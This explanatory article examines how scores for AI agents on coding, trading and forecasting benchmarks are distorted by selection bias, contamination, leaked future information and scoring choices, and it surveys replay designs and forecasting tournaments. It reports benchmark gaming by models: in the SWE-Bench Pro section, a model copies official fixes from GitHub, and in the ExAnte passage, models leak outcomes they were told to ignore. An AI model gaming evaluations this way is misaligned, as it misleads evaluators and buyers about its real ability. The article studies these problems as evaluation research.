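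The leaderboard in that simulation used a defence called the Ladder, which reveals a new score only if it is significantly better than the participant's previous best, and otherwise repeats that previous best. This stops participants from chasing tiny improvements, but the attacker could still learn which submission had caused each jump. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore suggest also adding random noise to the scores.

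Their contest was unusually easy to exploit, with only about 40 cases behind the public score and no limit on submissions. In practice, overfitting to a public test has often done little damage. Researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, when Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models stayed in much the same order, and gains on the old set came with even larger gains on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting, they should have been smaller on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

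Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They compared the scores participants saw during each contest with final scores on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results are reassuring about large tests, but many agent benchmarks are much smaller. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with 1.85 for the coding agent on 500 tasks. Selecting the version with the luckiest result could therefore inflate the coding agent's score by about ten times as much.

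Evidence on language models is harder to interpret. Leech and colleagues report that models generally do substantially worse on new versions of existing benchmarks, but the drop could come from tuning, memorized tasks or harder questions.

Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on training a model to suit a particular test, fine-tuning a language model on different data mixtures of the same total size. When the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests similar to those on Chatbot Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added Arena data helped little on other tasks. Companies with popular models have plenty of this data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of everything the site collected.

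LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and gives little information about human votes. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models tuned to do well on one of the two benchmarks. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one kind of request and barely at all on others.

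An improvement like that isn't due to luck, so it would appear again on new, similar requests, and neither the bootstrap nor new votes would remove it. A buyer could detect it only by testing the model on a different kind of work.

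## Contamination, and replays designed to prevent it

An agent that has already seen a test's answers doesn't have to work them out, unlike one that was only tuned to the test. Corrections for selection bias won't detect this contamination, as Gencay's oracle strategy showed. Preventing it requires knowing how answers reach a model.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public code on GitHub, so anyone could read the correct fixes before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models had seen them in training. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three models reproduced the original fix or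 exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's ID.

Memory is especially useful on faulty tasks. Engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentions. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to the score. *SOTA or Luck?* subtracts 0.9 points for selection bias on the same benchmark. But OpenAI describes only one of the 31 tasks in detail.

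Training data can also contain the answers in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that look different from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the test problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They also found exact copies of about half of a set of logic puzzles, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

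For MBPP, it is debatable whether this counts as contamination. One of the duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will contain. But similar examples can raise scores a lot. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when only 4 in 10,000 training examples were rewritten items, the rate they estimated for real training data.

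The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's own data, so this experiment shows what contamination at that rate could do but does not show that it affected Olmo's score. The effect also varies between benchmarks. On MBPP, training on rewritten items raised accuracy by 2 points on those items and by 7 points on the other items, which is hard to explain by memorization of particular answers.

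### Knowledge of what happened next

The answer to a forecasting question can leak even if the question itself never appears in the training data. Suppose an agent has to predict, as of March, whether a country will enter a recession by June. If the underlying model's training data runs to September, it may include hundreds of articles that mention the recession.

Zhang and Stadie show that even a vague memory of the outcome improves a model's score a lot. Say the recession happened and the model would have forecast 40% without any memory of it, for a Brier score of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. The Brier score squares the error, so halving the error cuts the score by three quarters.

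Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work well. In tests from *ExAnte* (2025), Claude and GPT-4o had leak rates of 64% to 84% when given a plain instruction to answer as though on a past date. In one case, Claude 3.5 was asked to predict a share's closing price and gave it to the cent. Asking the models to check their own answers reduced the leaks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. It proposes software that checks each claim in an answer separately, then has the model answer again using only the claims that pass. The software can check only what the model writes down, so later knowledge that affects an answer without being stated might still get through.

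*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measures how strongly a date alone can trigger this knowledge. The test gives a model one month's US economic data, limited to figures available at the time, and asks for eight trading ideas, each with a prediction of whether the market will rise or fall. Jia calculates how much more often the model predicts a fall in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, than in 36 months from calm years.

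Each month comes in four versions. One includes the date and other clues to the period, one includes only the date, and one includes neither. The fourth labels the real data with a false date 66 months away. If the model's output is pessimistic whenever the data is labeled 2008, regardless of the data itself, the pessimism comes from what the model learned about 2008 in training.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the predictions by the false dates instead of the true ones. All six models from 2026 showed significant effects from both true and false dates, as did four of the five from 2025. The test could measure three models from 2024, and none showed both effects. Newer training seems to matter more than model size, but Jia couldn't identify the cause.

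A model that predicts a falling market when given the date "September 2008" may not have memorized any particular share price, but selling that month is enough to make a strategy look excellent in a backtest.

Hiding the date helps, but it does not remove the knowledge from the model. For GPT-5.4 mini, other clues to the period widened the gap more than the date did. The results also depend on how a provider runs the model. When Jia ran one model at a different numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6. A full test of a mid-priced commercial model cost only $19 to $30, so a developer can afford to repeat it on the exact setup planned for a backtest.

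### Later web pages and early headlines

Agents that search the web can find answers that their models never learned. Researchers who test forecasting agents on past questions often limit the search to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib and colleagues, who showed how much leaked pages improve a model's Brier score, also measured how often the date filters fail. They fetched roughly 100 pages per question from each of two search engines:

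| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with information from after the question opened | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page containing a strong hint or the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41% | 55% |

An agent that reads only five pages would encounter the answer less often. A language model also did the grading, and its grades exactly matched human grades on 76% of 134 pages, though most of the disagreements were small.

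The filters fail for several reasons. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, so it passed a filter set to 2021, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An article from 2016 had a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Some pages carry the wrong date, so checking the date on the page doesn't always help.

The hardest leak to remove is one where the absence of information reveals the answer. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war. Leaks are more common for older questions because websites have had longer to update their pages. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

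Coding agents have the same problem, since the fix they need is usually on GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. The other 114 are about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, so copying could have added about 16 points to the model's score.

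Trading tests can leak information from only minutes into the future. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 closing price. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a simple rule on headlines from 2026. The rule buys a share for one day after good news about earnings or the company's outlook, and bets against it after bad news.

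The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is 0.01%) when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at the close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline counted only from its publication time and trades were made at the next market opening. Nearly all of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned 103 basis points each in the first version, because they were made at a price set before the news came out, and lost 8.3 each in the second.

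### What the detectors miss

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for matching text. GPT-3's developers looked for overlaps of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several such filters to the semantic duplicates they found. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 11% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP. So a developer can truthfully report having filtered the data even though nearly all of these duplicates are still in it.

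A canary string is a unique marker that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can leave documents containing it out of their training data, and researchers can check whether a finished model can reproduce it. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article on contaminated training data, gives BIG-bench as an example of a benchmark with a canary. A canary protects only the files that contain it, so it doesn't protect a copy without the marker or the GitHub project from which SWE-bench took a task.

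Another approach is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. The best-known example is GSM1k, from 2024, which imitates a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K. Some models of the time, including Llama 3 8B, scored as much as 10% higher on the original, according to *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*. The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. A close imitation can also hide contamination. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of a benchmark helped just as much with the other half, so training on a whole benchmark would probably also raise scores on a good imitation.

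A natural way to check dated questions for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. In an early example from the same article, GPT-4 easily solved Codeforces problems from before September 2021 but struggled with newer ones. Zhang and Stadie found that this check can suggest contamination where there is none. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, because their background knowledge was more up to date for the earlier questions.

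One proposed way to separate recency from leakage is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. If a model's Brier score is 0.12 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.17 for those that resolved just after, leakage near the cutoff improves the score by about 0.05. This doesn't show how much leakage affects questions from a year earlier.

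It also requires the right cutoff date. Jia could compare measured and official cutoffs for seven models, and five of them stopped recalling market outcomes three to eight months before the official date. A researcher looking for a jump at the official date could easily find none. The error is less worrying for someone who only wants clean questions, because these models had already stopped recalling outcomes by the official date.

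The other option is to compare the tested model with an older one whose cutoff falls before all the questions. Suppose the older model's Brier score gets worse by 0.02 between the earlier and later questions, and the tested model's gets worse by 0.06. The extra 0.04 is the estimated effect of leakage. This works only if both models' scores would have worsened by the same amount without leakage. A weak older model makes the estimate too high because it has little useful knowledge even for the earlier questions, so its score worsens less on the later ones.

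Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on pairs of models, one of which had been deliberately trained on leaked information. The methods detected the leak and did not flag the clean model. When Zhang and Stadie tested leading commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five other models that had looked suspicious on a simple before-and-after comparison, although the tests could have missed small leaks.

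### Replacing the tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

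Those two figures imply that models passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of these passes, since reviewers found such tests in 4% to 9% of all tasks, depending on the review. Fixes copied from GitHub may explain some of the rest.

The repaired version, from October 2026, has 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on it, and 480 of the original 731 tasks were repaired or removed. Agents can no longer use the internet during the test, except to connect to their own model. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. On a harder set of 51 tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The original tasks were public, so models may have learned them in training, and blocking the internet doesn't remove that knowledge. This hardly matters any more for the leading models,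 because the full benchmark no longer separates them.

Some benchmarks instead keep adding new tasks. LiveBench regularly replaces questions, and LiveCodeBench collects problems from recent programming contests along with their dates. SWE-rebench does this for coding agents. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe how software builds the tasks automatically:

1. Collect about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub that are linked to a reported problem.
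2. Keep those that fix a single problem, include tests and meet some other conditions, which leaves about 153,400.
3. Have a language model read each project's files and write instructions for installing it. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
4. Run the tests before and after the original fix. At least one must fail before it, and all must pass afterwards.

This produced 21,336 tasks, and the developers chose 294 of them for the first benchmark. By June 2026 the leaderboard had 860 tasks, in monthly sets (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). The developers run every model themselves with the same simple scaffold, which also prevents companies from submitting only their best run.

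The drawback is task quality. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a task's tests are fair, and it agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Given how many flaws the engineers found in SWE-Bench Pro, a collection that relies on this kind of check probably contains many broken tasks.

Monthly sets are also small. With 60 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Each month's tasks may be easier or harder than the last, so the developers have to rerun older models to show that a new one is better. The tasks are new only to models with earlier training cutoffs, and next year's models may have trained on this year's set.

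### Trading only after the cutoff

StockBench, a 2025 benchmark for trading agents, applies the same idea to markets. Agents manage 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index over months that fall after their models' training cutoffs. This keeps the models from relying on memory of the test period, but the test covers only a short period in a single market, as Wang points out.

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses only recent data, but controls more strictly what the agent sees. Agents manage an imaginary $1 million in S&P 500 shares from March 2 to May 1, 2026, after the cutoff of every model tested. Every piece of data is labeled with the time it became available. For a quarterly report, this is when the US regulator accepted it, not the end of the quarter it covers. The software blocks data that became available after the moment of decision, and each run ends with a certificate that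 records the contamination result as pass, fail or unknown.

The rankings from those 44 trading days are unstable. GPT-5 came first of five models when each chose a portfolio once and held it, but last when they traded every day. The daily results come from a single run per model. Cai and colleagues also adjusted their prompts on data that overlapped the test period. They disclose this and present the returns as upper limits, but the results may still contain selection bias.

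### How rta-bench-1 replays the market

Longer records require going back to years that the models may remember. Wang built rta-bench-1, released in November 2026, to test agents on such years while limiting leaks and measuring those that remain. It covers three periods in the US market: the crash and recovery of 2020, the long decline of 2022, and the mostly rising market from January 2 to November 11, 2026. Agents can buy shares in any of 56 large companies.

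Every fifth trading day, after the close, the agent receives prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per company. A headline appears only if it came out before the close, and when the publication time is unclear, the software assumes a later one. The agent replies with its orders, which go through at the next day's opening price, with costs deducted.

Agents play each period in two ways. A named run shows the real companies and dates. A blind run replaces company names with codes such as S01 and dates with day numbers, and rescales every share price to start at 100. It also hides any names and dates that appear in the headlines.

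The look-ahead check then tests whether the software leaked future information to the agent. It feeds the model's recorded replies into three copies of the market, each with random prices and headlines after a chosen day. Everything the agent saw up to that day should match the original run. If anything differs, the agent was receiving information from the future. The check takes almost no computing because it needs no new replies from the model.

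Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, 48 cases in all. One leak matched headlines by calendar date, and another added the next day's returns to the prompt. The first version of the check missed 12 of the 48, all in 2026. Most of the leaks lasted only one day, and the agent made no decisions on any of the three days chosen for 2026. After Wang moved the chosen days to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

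Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta completed 91 runs. Wang divided each run's return into exposure, the part explained by holding the market or a particular style of stock, and alpha, the remainder, which may reflect skill. No run had a significant alpha. If none of the agents had skill and the runs were independent, luck would have produced four or five such runs.

A single run is weak evidence, since its alpha would have to be around 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all the runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents as a group almost certainly weren't picking stocks well. Their individual trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same industry on the same day.

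The models were mid-sized or small, and they worked from public prices and headlines with no research tools. A stronger model that could look things up might do better.

GPT-5.6 Luna remembered some past stock moves, but showing it real names didn't improve its forecasts. Wang asked the model, without giving it any data, how particular stocks had moved during 20-day stretches of 2022, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For stretches after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. Across all the models, named runs earned 1.3 points more than matching blind runs, but their returns also followed the market more closely, so agents that saw the names seem mainly to have held more stock.

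### What replay gains and what it can't guarantee

The main advantage of replay is that models can be tested on the same days repeatedly. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. In a live trading contest each day happens once, so a model released next year cannot trade the days that today's models traded.

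Replay also allows controlled experiments. Wang reran two of the models without headlines, and their returns changed by an average of −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7). Giving them another company's headlines made no measurable difference either. Showing them the evening's headlines early also had no measurable effect, because their orders still went through at the next opening, when prices already reflected the news. The headline rule made its large false profit only by trading on the early headline at the old price, so filling orders at the next opening is a useful safeguard even when some timestamps are wrong.

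But the look-ahead check covers only information that changes when the software scrambles the future. The list of 56 companies stays the same in every copy of the market, and Wang chose companies that are large today. Holding all of them equally in 2020 earned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Some of that gap comes from knowing which companies would do well, and an agent benefits from that knowledge just by choosing from the list.

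The check can't detect memorisation either, because the model's recorded replies are the same in every copy. Blind runs reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days and recovers by August is easy to recognise as 2020, even with every name and date hidden. All six models had cutoffs after 2022, so only the 2026 period was free of contamination for any of them, and for three it was only partly free.

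New models can be tested on old trading days, but the results become less trustworthy with each new model. The training data of a model trained in 2027 may cover all three periods in rta-bench-1. Its scores would still be useful for comparing two prompts or two sets of tools on that model, provided neither makes its memory of those periods more useful. Comparing it with an older model would require a new period that begins after both models' training cutoffs.

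## Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments always use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so, unlike replays, they don't become less trustworthy with each new model. Two tournaments, ForecastBench and FutureEval, also recruit skilled human forecasters, so their results can be used to compare AI with people.

### From a question to a score

ForecastBench is a good example of the process because software does most of the work. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation, starts a new round every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how a round works:

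1. The software collects 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, which come from websites where people already bet on or forecast the answer, such as Polymarket. The other half are dataset questions, which the software writes from templates and public data. One asked whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher in a year's time.
2. About ten days before the forecasts are due, the software freezes the questions and records a current value for each one. For a market question, this is the market price, which works as a probability.
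3. Each forecaster submits a probability for every question by the due date.
4. Every night, the software checks which questions have resolved, meaning that the answer has become known.
5. It gives each forecast on a resolved question a Brier score.
6. It adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions.

A model gains little by skipping hard questions on ForecastBench. ForecastBench's software fills in 50% for any missing forecast and leaves out models that answer fewer than 95% of the questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data.

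The difficulty adjustment is necessary because a model that joins in 2026 answers different questions from one that joined in 2025. On market questions, the software subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. For example, 39 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) took part in July 2024. On the 57 resolved market questions from that round, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.017, and a negative score means that they beat the market.

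Dataset questions have no market price, so the software estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' results. It treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and estimates all these numbers together. If models typically score 0.05 worse on one question than on the others, that question counts as 0.05 harder.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two forecasters on the same questions, so it doesn't need this adjustment. Its head-to-head score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the first forecaster gave to what happened and q is the probability the second gave.

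Suppose a team of bots gives an event a 60% chance and a team of professionals gives it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22.3. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47.0, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the professionals gave it only 25%. If the true probability is 75%, the bots' expected score is 0.75 × (−22.3) + 0.25 × 47.0, or about −5 points.

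The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event happens after the bots gave it 1% and the professionals gave it 5%, the bots score −161 on that question. Over 99 questions, this one mistake would lower their average by 1.6 points.

### FutureEval

FutureEval is Metaculus's series of AI tournaments. Metaculus analysed the spring 2026 season, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). More than 60 of the bots were Metaculus's own, and outside developers competed for $50,000. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the scored questions.

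A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. The Pros had three days, but the bots answered at the end of that period, so neither side had later news. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts to stop the bots from copying them. The Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

The main comparison is between a team of the ten Pros and a team of ten bots. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If Metaculus had chosen the ten bots that did best on the 99 shared questions, luck would have inflated the bot team's score on them. The winning bot's average score on those questions has a standard error of about 3 points. If all 173 bots were equally good and had independent luck of that size, the ten highest scorers would average about 6 points above their true level.

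Metaculus instead ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros didn't answer. Good luck on those questions doesn't help a bot on the shared ones, so the 99 shared questions are out-of-sample data for the team. Only six of the ten selected bots were among the ten best on the shared questions. The bot cassi ranked fourth on them but wasn't selected for the team.

The bot team has never beaten the Pros, but it has come close in 2026:

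| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

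The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, except for the interval, which follows roughly from the p-value.

The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome 41% every time the Pros gave it 50%, and −1.25 if they gave it 49.4%. The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The further change in the summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equally good. The spring interval, for example, runs from a lead of almost 5 points for the Pros to a lead of more than 2 for the bots.

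The Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions in spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 64% win rate doesn't show that the Pros were more accurate. In the earlier example, the professionals said 75% and the bots said 60%. If the true chance was 65%, the bots' forecast was closer, but the professionals would still score better whenever the event happened.

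The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (+3.5 points), and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). There were only 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions, so these differences could easily be luck.

Individual Pros still did better than the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, although only four did in summer. Their individual scores may have benefited from the group discussion. Combining bots improves their scores a lot. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team. But adding weak bots eventually makes a team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

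Metaculus also runs dozens of bots that share one prompt but use different models, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of its scaffold. The best of these simple bots came second out of 96 in Q2 2025, but only 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that developers have become better at building forecasting systems around the models. The fall from second place is consistent with this, but relative to the size of the field, the best bot's rank barely changed between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

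It is harder to say what makes a scaffold good. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring season and tested whether 33 features of their bots were correlated with performance. Four had a p-value below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on one leaderboard, provides similar evidence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup on August 20. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

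### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the tournament leaderboard, lets developers use any tools and combine several models. A new entry appears on it only after 50 days, because early rankings are too unstable. A preliminary leaderboard shows results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. These scores are on the ordinary Brier scale, not relative to the market. The researchers extended the trend and predicted that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

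Parity with the superforecasters appears to have come slightly earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

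The p-values for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. The data are consistent with equal accuracy but also with a moderate difference.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, responded with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Current models and the superforecasters have never answered the same questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. For market questions, the adjustment assumes that prices in 2026 are as accurate as prices in 2024 were. If the markets have become more accurate since then, a given adjusted score is harder for a model to achieve now than it was for the superforecasters.

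Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and had little chance to update their forecasts. This is a fair objection to the word "superforecasters" in the headline, but FutureEval has neither problem. Its Pros answered the same questions as the bots at the same time and could discuss them, and the bots still came close to the Pros. Good Judgment had praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date and noted that the Pros were winning "by a large margin". About six weeks later, Metaculus published the spring results, in which most of that margin was gone.

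Good Judgment also suspects that some models do well on market questions by copying the frozen market price that ForecastBench gives entrants. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

But the scoring limits how much a forecaster can gain by copying the market. Repeating the market price from the due date gives an adjusted score of zero. The frozen price is about ten days older and slightly less accurate, so repeating it gives a score of about +0.008, which is slightly worse.

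Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but the test uses the price from the due date, which is more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than copying the price shown.

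ForecastBench now reports these results on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The market scores in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's simple models without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the frozen price | 68.1 |
| A forecaster who repeats the frozen price | 70.9 |
| A forecaster who repeats the due-date price | 72.3 |
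| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The simple models do much better when they see the market price, but they would do better still by just repeating it. Cassi's system scored about 4 points more than an up-to-date price would have, so copying the price can't explain its result. It could have combined prices from several markets or been lucky. The superforecasters also saw the frozen prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

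Cassi's lead over the market is significant when considered alone (p = 0.004). Dominus argues that it needs no correction for multiple tests because the institute named Cassi's system before the analysis began. But the institute named it because it topped the same leaderboard, so it was still selected as the best of several hundred entries. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters (p = 0.017), who were the intended human comparison from the start.

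Scores on the Brier Index aren't comparable between dates. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI entry at 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had dropped to 75.6 without making any new forecasts. The index adds the average difficulty of all the market questions to each adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%. Cassi was ahead of the superforecasters in August with 76.6, but would wrongly appear to be behind if that score were compared with their 80.3 from April.

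Good Judgment also questions whether market questions require much judgment, since sports or climate databases can answer some of them. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. As better evidence, it cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. That test was a backtest that went back only to November 2024, and it covers few decisions because the US central bank schedules just eight a year.

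The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. Good Judgment objects that another single round would also soon be out of date.

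The institute does not appear to have published results from the new round by early December 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written on November 19 after conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July result. If the new superforecasters answer the same questions as current models, researchers can compare them directly instead of extrapolating from 2024.

### Prophet Arena, FutureX and the World Cup

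Other live tests focus more on how agents reach their forecasts, or on a single kind of event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduces Prophet Arena, which continuously collects new forecasting tasks and divides each one into stages so that researchers can see where a model goes wrong. The paper found that many models were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But the models also misremembered past events and misread their sources. As the outcome approached, they took in new information more slowly than markets did. The paper's detailed analysis covers 100 events.

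*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that search the web. It gathers questions and answers automatically, and its first evaluation compared 25 models and agents. By March 2026, agents were submitting answers every Wednesday, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). The questions have four levels of difficulty, from multiple-choice questions with a few options to open-ended questions about things that change quickly. The hardest level counts for 40% of the overall score and the easiest for 10%.

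The 2026 football World Cup provided 104 matches in 39 days, and several teams of researchers used them to test language models. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCup Arena*, asked six models for seven predictions per match, such as the result and the exact score. (A similarly named test, WorldCupArena, is by a different team.) Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models for the probability of a win, draw or loss and an imaginary bet of up to $100. Three models took part in both tests:

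| | Six-model test | Four-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Time of forecast | In the hours before kickoff | About a day before |
| Information | Web search and a prepared file on each team | Web search |
| Form of answer | One choice per question | Probabilities and a bet |
| Results predicted correctly, out of 104: | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 68 |
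| Bookmakers' favourite | 67 | 71 |

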